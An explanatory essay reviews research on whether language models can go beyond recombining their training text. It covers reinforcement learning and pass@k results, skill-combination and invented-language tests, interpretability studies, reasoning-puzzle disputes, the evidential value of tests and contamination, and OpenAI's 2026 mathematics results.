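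How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it gave 457.6. The correct answer is 490.2.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer's probability with Bayes' theorem:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is how probable the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. If the model could decode perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter. But when a model decodes imperfectly, several candidates remain possible. Suppose the coded letters fit the correct rare word ten times as well as a wrong common word, but the common word is fifty times as probable in general. The wrong word is then five times as likely as the right one. GPT-4 made errors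 of this kind, which are easy to miss because they read well. It turned the invented name "Annathon" into "Annabeth", and when it decoded a message with a shift of 12, it turned a dull sentence about planning into one about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

As McCoy and colleagues say, these results don't establish a limit on what language models can do. They claim only that some cases are harder for the models than others. They therefore used simple prompts, although they knew that asking for intermediate steps can raise accuracy a lot. They also set aside the effects of post-training, which both models had gone through.

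A year later, the same team tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that o1-preview did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks. It was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, compared with 100% for ordinary acronyms.

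Output probability still affected the model's performance. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. The effect of task frequency reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words began with the letter *i*, the model was noticeably better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

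McCoy and colleagues concluded that training for reasoning reduces a model's sensitivity to probability but may not remove it. They suggest that adding parts that don't work with probabilities, such as a module that runs Python code, might help. A deployed system with such a module could decode any shift cipher with a few lines of code. Their findings are a good guide to where a model without tools is likely to make mistakes, but they tested a model from September 2024, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

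### What changes when correct answers earn a reward

Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a different objective. For mathematics and code, the reward *r* for an attempt *y* at a problem *x* is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training tries to raise the average reward:

J = average of *r*(*x*, *y*) over problems *x* and the model's own attempts *y*

The human text no longer appears in this formula. In the Canberra example, a model that answers "Canberra" 70% of the time earns an average reward of 0.7, and one that always gives that answer earns 1. Even if only one writer in ten had known the capital, the best possible model under this objective would get it right every time, and a model that copied the writers' mistakes would earn a low reward.

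*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this shift from only minimising prediction errors to maximising rewards may be one of the main reasons for o1's better reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the details of how o1 works.

The argument from human text doesn't apply to this objective, but in practice the model has to produce a correct attempt before training can reinforce it. Suppose it makes eight attempts at each problem. If each has a 1% chance of being correct, at least one of the eight will be correct about 8% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, this happens about once in 125,000 rounds of eight. Pre-training determines these starting chances, so it could still limit what the model learns later.

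### New ability, or the same ability made reliable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this limit shows up in practice. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's *k* attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@*k* for a large *k* shows which problems the model can solve at all.

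Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@128. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves each in 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first, so pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

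Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, fell.

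With enough attempts, a model might guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had solved 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of them it had written at least one solution with valid reasoning. Luck is hardly a concern in programming, because an answer has to pass a series of tests.

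They also measured the probability the original model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that the original model was already likely to write them. They concluded that the training had made existing reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds. The probability evidence is thin, since it comes from two competition problems, with 16 solutions per model for each.

Not all later training had this effect. In distillation, developers train a small model on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model solved more problems than the original small model at every number of attempts tested. So the limit in these experiments came from the reinforcement learning, since the small model could learn more.

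Yue and colleagues blame only current methods of reinforcement learning. In Go, programs trained by reinforcement learning have found new strategies and surpassed human players. There are far more possible texts than moves in Go, and Yue and colleagues think that current training methods may not explore them well enough. They suggest more training, better exploration and tasks in which the model acts over several turns and sees the results. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 during training helped slightly, but the original model still outperformed the trained one in the end. They leave open whether reinforcement learning on a larger scale would change this.

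*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) echoes the title of Yue and colleagues' paper to make the opposite claim. A curriculum starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones, which could get around the shortage of correct attempts. A model with no realistic chance of solving a hard problem may solve easier ones that need some of the same steps. Once it can do those steps reliably, its chance on the hard problem may be high enough for training to work. If this succeeds, the limit Yue and colleagues found is due to the choice and order of the problems. That would be consistent with their results, because they tested particular methods and didn't claim to cover every possible one.

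Long tasks also blur the line between new ability and greater reliability. A model that gets each step of a solution right 80% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 87 attempts, so the problem would count as within its reach under pass@256. It completes a 100-step solution about once in five billion attempts, too rarely for any test to detect. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it completes the 20-step solution 82% of the time and the 100-step solution 37% of the time. The model can now solve problems it had almost no chance of solving before, without having learned any new kind of step.

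Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities also depends on what counts as one. If a capability is something a system can do reliably, a model that finds a proof once in 128 attempts doesn't yet have it, unless something else picks out the correct attempt. Reinforcement learning that raises the rate to nine in ten gives the model a new capability, even if it could already have written every sentence of the proof. The results of Yue and colleagues are evidence about where the reasoning comes from. They also show that training can make a model stop solving problems it used to solve occasionally, but they don't show that the trained model is limited to the level of the people who wrote its training text.

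### From the objective to the deployed system

Lin objects more generally to inferring limits from the pre-training objective. He distinguishes the model from the deployed system built around it, and says that the concerns about grounding, data and scale behind the phrase "stochastic parrots" don't imply that the objective limits what a deployed system can do. Once software acts on the model's output and feeds the results back, the model can choose what to do next by predicting the next token.

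His main example is GeneGPT, in which a language model answers questions about genes by querying public databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This shows that you can't infer a system's score from its model's training objective. It doesn't show that a model can surpass its sources, because most of the improvement presumably comes from the databases, which people compiled.

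PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers, comes closer to doing what the argument says is impossible. On questions about the research literature, 85.2% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 73.8% for experts with PhD-level training, who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. These experts hadn't written the papers. The people who had presumably knew their own findings, but none of them has read the whole literature.

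Lin also answers the related claim that a language model can only produce "the average of the internet". A model learns a range of possible continuations, including rare ones, and bland output usually results from choices such as a low temperature or training that favours generic phrasing. A system still needs some way to recognise which rare continuations are useful. AlphaEvolve, for example, has a language model propose solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several.

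A small chance of success per proposal is enough for such a search. If one proposal in 10,000 beats the best known solution and the evaluator can identify it, 50,000 proposals have a 99.3% chance of including at least one improvement. The model's average proposal can be mediocre, as long as the proposals vary and checking them takes little computation.

Lin notes that this works best when a system can check its output against explicit criteria, and less well when people disagree about what a good answer is. No program can check whether a historical essay weighs its evidence fairly, so training has to rely on human text and human ratings. Raters can often recognise a better essay than they could write, so the model can still become better than the writers. But if writers and raters share a mistaken belief, neither kind of training pushes the model away from it.

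## From recombining text to failing at new problems

A popular argument holds that a language model can only rearrange the text it was trained on, so it must fail at any problem for which that text offers no pattern to rearrange. On this view, a larger model would rearrange text more smoothly but fail at the same problems.

In his newspaper opinion piece *The AI reasoning myth*, Lisikh states this limit outright. He calls the obstacle "architectural, not scalar", arguing that the architecture of language models doesn't implement logical inference. But Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a slightly idealised transformer can carry out any procedure a computer can, including logical inference, given suitable parameters and enough written steps. Training may not find those parameters, but that would be a different obstacle from the one Lisikh describes.

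In *Can Machines Think Redux*, the blogger twilightpatriot tested the argument by asking models to list the Super Bowls, American football's yearly championship games, in which the winning score was a prime number. Every model failed, although each could list all the scores, or all the primes up to 1,000, when asked separately. One wrong entry came with the note "not a prime, but still fun to list". The blogger concluded that the models couldn't combine sports scores and primes because training text almost never mentions them together.

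The models may also have failed because they lacked working memory. A model that writes only the final list has to recall each score and check it before writing anything. Someone could test this by asking for all the scores first and then a verdict on each one. The models should then succeed if working memory was the problem, but still fail if the problem is the rare pairing of topics.

### Why recombination alone sets no limit

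Bender takes "stochastic" to allow for new combinations of text, so a model that writes a sentence nobody has written before can still be a "stochastic parrot". But this reading removes the simplest reason to expect a limit, because a system that can produce new combinations isn't confined to what it has read.

Recombination is also too common to explain why a system would fail. Programs are arrangements of a small set of instructions, and engineers can build any digital circuit from copies of a single part, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Knowing that a chip contains only NAND gates doesn't tell you whether it can play chess.

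What a system can write by recombining text depends on the size of the pieces. A system that could only rearrange whole paragraphs would never state a result that no paragraph contained. A language model arranges tokens, which usually include single characters, so every possible text is some sequence of them, including a proof of any theorem. The difficulty is finding that proof among the possible texts, almost all of which are gibberish.

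To show that recombining text limits what a system can do, a critic therefore has to say which combinations the system can't find or can't distinguish from worse ones.

In *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, the Turkish translation of their September 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender doubt that recent results on unsolved mathematics are as new as OpenAI announced. They add that proposed answers in mathematics and programming can be checked, which makes it easier to tune systems on such problems. That is a reason to expect slower progress where answers are harder to check, but it doesn't show that language models will fail at every new problem.

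### More combinations than any text contains

A model can't be looking up its answers in a table of what follows each context in its training text, because that table would be almost entirely empty. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^5, or about 3 × 10^23, different contexts of five tokens. A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of these, or about one in 20 billion.

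The comparison exaggerates the gap, because hardly any of those contexts make sense. But the number of sensible contexts still grows quickly with length, and most conversations soon reach a sequence of words that is not in the training text. When an n-gram model has no match, it falls back on shorter sequences, often with poor results, while a transformer computes its prediction as usual.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, make a similar count of skills instead of words. They describe the "stochastic parrots" view as the claim that everything a model learns to do was already in its training text. In their theory, understanding text takes several skills at once. One of their examples is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" refers to, a reader needs grammar, a grasp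 of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

Suppose there are 10,000 basic skills, which form about 4.2 × 10^14 sets of four. Suppose the training text consists of 150 billion paragraphs and each takes eight skills to understand. Eight skills contain 70 sets of four, so the whole text covers at most 10.5 trillion sets, or 2.5% of them. If a model is competent at 10% of all sets, it must have learned to handle at least three quarters of those sets without seeing their skills combined in training.

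Arora and Goyal also give a reason to expect such competence. They start from scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's loss to its size and the amount of training text, fitted to experiments. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because people could continue a text in many ways. The rest is excess loss, which comes partly from the model's misunderstandings. In the example above, a human reader is certain that the councilmen feared violence. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has an excess loss of about 0.69 at that point. According to one widely used scaling law, making both the model and its training text ten times as large roughly halves the excess.

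Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of text pieces. The theory assumes that each piece uses a random set of skills, so the mistakes can't all pile up on a large share of the skills, and the model must be fairly good at most of them. If the pieces are joined in pairs, and a pair counts as wrong when either half is wrong, then a bigger model that makes mistakes on only 5% of the pieces gets at most 10% of the pairs wrong. Each joined text uses twice as many random skills, which can be treated as random pairs of skills, so the same mathematics guarantees that the bigger model is as good at pairs as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase in scale gives the same guarantee for sets of four.

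Arora and Goyal assume the scaling law holds and limit their guarantee to text of the same kind as the training text, excluding problems from a different distribution. Getting both halves of a joined text right also doesn't prove that a model can use two skills together in one sentence.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, tested that more directly in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They drew *k* skills at random from a list of 101, added one of 100 topics, and asked a model to write a short text that showed all the skills. One task required a few sentences about duelling that contained a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. For *k* = 5, there are about 7.9 billion such tasks.

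Most models in the Skill-Mix test did much worse when asked to combine more than two or three skills, while GPT-4 still did reasonably well with five. The researchers estimated that many of these combinations were unlikely to occur in GPT-4's training text and took its performance as a sign that it was going beyond parroting. Their results are open to question because language models, including GPT-4, did the grading and people checked only a sample. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) later trained smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. Those models also improved at combining four and five, which suggests they had learned something about combining skills in general.

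### Following the rules of an invented language

A model could still score well on Skill-Mix by using familiar phrases that happen to suit several skills. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to design tasks in which familiar phrases would lead to the wrong answer. They described the rules of made-up languages in ordinary English and gave no examples of correct output.

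Zimmerman and colleagues were testing what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, can ultimately explain everything a model does. They attribute this hypothesis to the way people use the phrase "stochastic parrot", not to the 2021 paper. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, the base version of Llama 3, and Qwen with and without its chain of thought, and collected 50 outputs per task from each.

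For one group of tasks, the researchers used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In the baseline condition, they asked for an ordinary English story. In the second, they listed the rare pairs in the prompt but still asked for an English story. In the third, they presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models only repeated whatever the prompt contained, the second and third conditions should have given similar results. The table shows the median share of letter pairs that came from the list, after the researchers removed comments and other extra text.

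| Model | English story, no list | English story, with the list | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen with chain of thought | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The second group of tasks required sentences in which every verb had an extra, irrelevant verb beside it, marked with the ending "-qw". When the prompt also specified that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models produced verb pairs that were less similar. This differs from ordinary text, where neighbouring verbs usually fit together.

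The translation tasks were the hardest. In one of them, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, while "-jx" changed from present to past. A model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did. Another translation had about 17 rules. Its correct answer was mostly digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with chain of thought had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen occasionally matched the answer key exactly.

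The researchers also searched eight large training datasets for 19 strings from the prompts and answers, to check whether the models had seen the tasks before. Only one string turned up, a few times and in unrelated contexts.

These results count heavily against the strong hypothesis. It is hard to see how the frequency of letter pairs in English could produce the right tense endings in a language with its own rules. But this hypothesis is easy to argue against, and rejecting it doesn't rule out most other readings of the phrase. Bender, for example, could say that a model following a written rule still has no communicative intent.

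The experiments also have weaknesses. Beating random strings is an easy test for a translation. The prompts for the second and third story conditions differed in more than the instruction, and a copying mistake made two thirds of the prompts in the second condition identical when they should have varied. The paper is a preprint that covers only some of the planned tasks. Most importantly, the evidence is weakest for Llama, the only model tested that had been trained on little more than text prediction. Its use of rare pairs in the new language (a median of 0.04%) wasn't reliably different from its use of them when they were only listed. So the strong results may depend on post-training. Since all current chatbots have had post-training, this possibility doesn't support predicting a limit for them.

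Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the models reason. They found that the models did worse when they couldn't use familiar words in familiar ways, which fits the earlier work by McCoy and colleagues. Most models did worse at writing in rare letter pairs, which is a single instruction, than at the double verbs, which involve two or three.

### What researchers have found inside models

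Researchers can't tell from correct output alone how a model produced it. To find out, they have to look at the numbers inside the model and, ideally, change them to see how the output changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with a small transformer called Othello-GPT. Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing discs and flipping their opponent's. The model learned from 20 million randomly generated games, written as lists of squares such as "F5, D6, C3", without being given the board or the rules. After training, only about 0.01% of its predicted moves were illegal.

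The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the position of every disc from the model's internal numbers. The probe was right for about 98% of squares. A probe might find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers to match a board with one disc flipped. The model's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that no real game could reach, where remembered move sequences would not help.

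They also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any of the games that began with it. On those games, it still predicted illegal moves only about 0.02% of the time. This is strong evidence that a model trained only on prediction can learn some of the structure behind its data. But the evidence comes from one small game with simple and complete rules, so it doesn't show that a chatbot has learned the structure of tax law in a similar way.

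In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers studied their company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of it from components that respond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these components affected one another. In one test, the model had to continue a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Components for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" component, the line ended in "habit". When they activated a component for "green" instead, the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

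Although the model produced one token at a time, a word it hadn't reached yet influenced the words before it, so predicting the next token doesn't rule out planning ahead. Planning matters to the argument about recombination because it is a way of choosing between combinations. But training text contains many rhymes, so the test doesn't show that the model can plan in unfamiliar situations. The researchers also said that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

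### Incoherent maps and many small rules

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that performed its task almost perfectly with a very odd representation of the world. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Nearly all the turns the models suggested were possible, and the models usually found valid routes between starting points and destinations that hadn't been paired in the training data.

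To check for a coherent map, the researchers tested whether the models gave the same possible onward routes after different routes to the same corner. Often they didn't. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' directions, it included nonexistent streets that ran over other streets at impossible angles. Detours also exposed the problem, and in one test, disrupting 1% of the route cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

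Models trained on random routes formed better maps than models trained on efficient ones, probably because random routes include more of the possible turns at each corner. The team also tested two Othello models, and only the one trained on random games represented the board coherently. So good predictions on ordinary cases don't guarantee a sound internal model, but better data can produce one, which means the incoherent maps don't reflect a limit on transformers in general.

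In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how language models do arithmetic. They found that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each respond to a simple pattern, and found no sign of the method taught in school. One part of the network might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another when one of the numbers is even. Each rule slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit it, and the correct answer usually ends up the most probable. When the researchers switched off the parts that carried a certain rule, accuracy fell mainly on the problems to which that rule applied.

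Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of AI reasoning "far from settled". Its title fits these findings, but a wrong reason in this sense can still give a right answer. The Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the rough size of the sum, and another worked out that it had to end in 5. If the estimate is between 90 and 99, the only possible answer is 95, so the two rules together give the exact sum even though neither is enough alone.

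Rules like these can also be useful outside the task where researchers find them. The components that handle last digits were also active when the model predicted the year in a journal reference, which meant adding the volume number to the year the journal started.

Small rules have a limited range. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum in the millions. Because numbers can be arbitrarily long, a model that answers immediately with a fixed set of range rules should fail once the numbers are long enough. This limit disappears if the model writes the sum out by the school method, which needs only small rules for single digits and carrying. People do long multiplication in much the same way, using memorised times tables.

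So a model that relies on heuristics will probably fail outside the range they cover. To establish that this limits all language models, a critic would have to show that training can't produce the procedure for repeating small steps, or that no model can follow it reliably.

### Tests on longer and altered problems

Gary Marcus has argued since 2012 that deep learning has no obvious way to perform logical inferences. His *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* cites a review from Caltech and Stanford that collects many kinds of reasoning failure, including failures by systems sold as reasoning models. A long list of failures shows that the problem is widespread, but whether they imply a limit depends on what happened when researchers returned to the same tasks. For three well-known experiments, what happened is fairly clear.

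*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. The researchers represented each problem as a graph of steps so they could make it longer without changing its nature. Without written steps, GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers, 4% with four-digit numbers and none with five-digit numbers. The team also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones, even when its training included written steps.

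Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of a calculation to parts they had seen in training. When a model got an answer right, its training data was more likely to contain the intermediate steps. The models were also better at the first and last digits of a product, which depend on only a few digits of the input. These findings supported the recombination argument, and the conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2023.

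Later work changed the training. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a model about a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, to write out the steps of a multiplication, then removed the steps a few at a time until it answered directly. It multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. This shows that four or five digits is not a ceiling, though the model had practised on nine-digit numbers. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested models on numbers longer than those in their training. They gave each digit a marker for its place in the number, trained transformers on additions of up to 20 digits, and reached up to 99% accuracy on additions of 100 digits. The earlier failures on longer numbers were at least partly due to how models keep track of position.

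GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Apple, changed problems without making them longer. The team turned 100 school mathematics questions from a popular benchmark into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers. A system that understood the questions should do equally well on every set. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from set to set. The size of the drop differed a lot between models, with one small Mistral model losing about nine percentage points and GPT-4o losing 0.3.

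Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied that chance would produce much of the variation. If a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of four points, so scores from 72 to 88 are normal even if the wording makes no difference. They added that the new questions may involve larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder.

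In a second experiment from the same paper, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers added a remark to each question that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, the best reasoning model at the time.

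The mistake looks like pattern-matching, since numbers in school problems are nearly always there to be used. People might make it too for the same reason, but the researchers didn't test any for comparison. The much smaller drop for o1-preview suggests that the weakness varies with training. The experiment found the weakness in models from 2024 but doesn't show that later models must have it.

Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one.

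Ordinary models did better than reasoning models on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. The reasoning models used more tokens as the puzzles got harder, but then fewer as they approached the difficulty at which they failed completely, although they had plenty left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

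A steady rate of small mistakes would also look like a collapse, because every extra disk doubles the length of the solution.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution if 1% of moves are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0% | 2% |

Errors of this kind can't explain why one model solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few worked examples of the river puzzle at that size, and the recombination argument predicts that models will fail when examples are scarce.

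Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Claude Opus as an author. He later described it as partly a joke, but it made two serious objections. The first was that long solutions exceed the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, 13 disks need about 82,000. This is correct, but the models were already failing at ten disks, which need only about 10,000. The second, more damaging objection was that some of the larger river puzzles have no solution, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. The test had counted the models as failing when they didn't solve these puzzles. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

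In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments. When they used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. The models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they worked through it in stages. So the original team had found a real weakness on the Tower of Hanoi but overstated the models' difficulty with river crossings.

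In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues then used a system of language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly. The software gave a model the current position and requested a single move, repeating the request until one answer was ahead of the others by a set number of votes.

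Voting makes a large difference if mistakes are independent. Suppose a model gets 1% of single moves wrong, and the software samples answers until one move leads by four votes. Even if all the wrong answers are the same, a wrong move wins about once in 96 million moves. The chance of any mistake in a million moves is then about 1%, compared with near-certain failure without voting.

The prompts told the models which strategy to follow, so this success shows that a deployed system can carry out a very long procedure. Finding the strategy for an unfamiliar puzzle is a different task, and the 11-move river puzzle tests it better because it is too short for small mistakes to add up and, according to Shojaee and colleagues, too rare on the web for a model to have memorised the answer.

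## Whether evidence can settle the question

A test can help decide between two views only if the people who hold them expect different results. Bender denies that the phrase "stochastic parrot" is a hypothesis, and neither the phrase nor Bender and Koller's definition of meaning predicts a test score. Test results therefore cannot count against them, and nobody can use them to infer that a model will fail a test.

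A critic who says language models will never do a particular task is making a prediction that one success can refute but failures alone can't prove. People who deny that there is such a limit claim that some language model will eventually succeed. One success would prove them right, but no number of failures could prove them wrong, because someone can always build another model. An enthusiast who answers every failure with "wait for the next version" is therefore as hard to refute as a critic who never names a task.

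### What a pass and a failure are worth

Few real tests are clean enough to refute anything outright, but they can still make a limit more or less probable. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

odds of a limit after the result = odds before × P(result | limit) / P(result | no limit)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a kind of model is limited on some class of problems. The first test has been on the web for years, so a limited model may have seen the answers. Suppose it passes 20% of the time, and a model without the limit passes 60% of the time because capable models also make mistakes. A pass multiplies the odds of a limit by 20/60, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A failure multiplies the odds by 80/40 and raises the probability to 67%.

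A model with a limit might pass on an unpublished problem only 1% of the time, through a leak or a marking error. If a model passes, the probability that it has such a limit would then fall below 2%.

| Test | Limited model passes | Unlimited model passes | Probability of a limit after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly in the training data | 20% | 60% | 25% | 67% |
| Unpublished | 1% | 60% | 1.6% | 71% |
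| Unpublished and extremely hard | 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 51% |

Keeping the problem secret makes a pass far more informative but hardly changes how informative a failure is. Failure on an extremely hard problem provides almost no information, since nearly every system would fail.

Five independent failures on unpublished problems like those in the second row would raise the probability of a limit to 99%, but failures are often not independent. In the river-crossing puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues set, every model failed the larger versions because those versions had no solution. A model without the limit would have failed them too, so these failures should not change the probability of a limit, however many models are tested.

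### Contamination

The usual objection to a high score is contamination, meaning that the test questions or close variants of them were in the training data. In the calculation above, contamination raises a limited model's chance of passing. If it raised that chance to 60%, a pass would not be evidence for or against a limit.

Developers can also prepare a model for a test without leaking any of its questions. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that as more money has come to depend on benchmark scores, developers have increasingly trained systems on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them. A system trained this way may do well on the test but worse on real work that differs only slightly from it. Outsiders can check for leaked questions only if they can search the training data, which most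 companies keep private.

Unsolved problems avoid the simplest form of contamination, because there is no answer to leak, but they don't avoid every form. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denied it. If the allegation were true, the result would be weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, even if the proof were correct.

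### The mathematics record of 2026

Mathematics has produced the most informative successes, because experts can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that leading experts had set in their own fields. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the experts solved them. The test is well designed because people other than the developer chose the problems and already knew an answer to each.

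The next result went further, because nobody had known the answer. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that, for any fixed δ above zero, the maximum eventually stays below *n*^(1+δ). On 20 May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor, *n*^0.014, is only about 1.2 for a million points, but it grows without limit, so the conjecture is false. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recounts that OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper.

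In August OpenAI released ten more results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution.

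That gap matters more for the largest release. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. OpenAI has not made the prompts public. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

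The value of a large batch of problems as evidence depends almost entirely on how well the proofs are checked. Suppose checkers mistakenly accept a wrong proof from a limited model on 1% of problems. That is a small risk for one problem named in advance, but over 4,000 problems it yields about 40 false successes, so news that a model has solved at least one of them is no evidence against a limit. If checkers accept only one wrong proof in a million, the chance of any false success among the 4,000 is about 0.4%, and the same news is very strong evidence.

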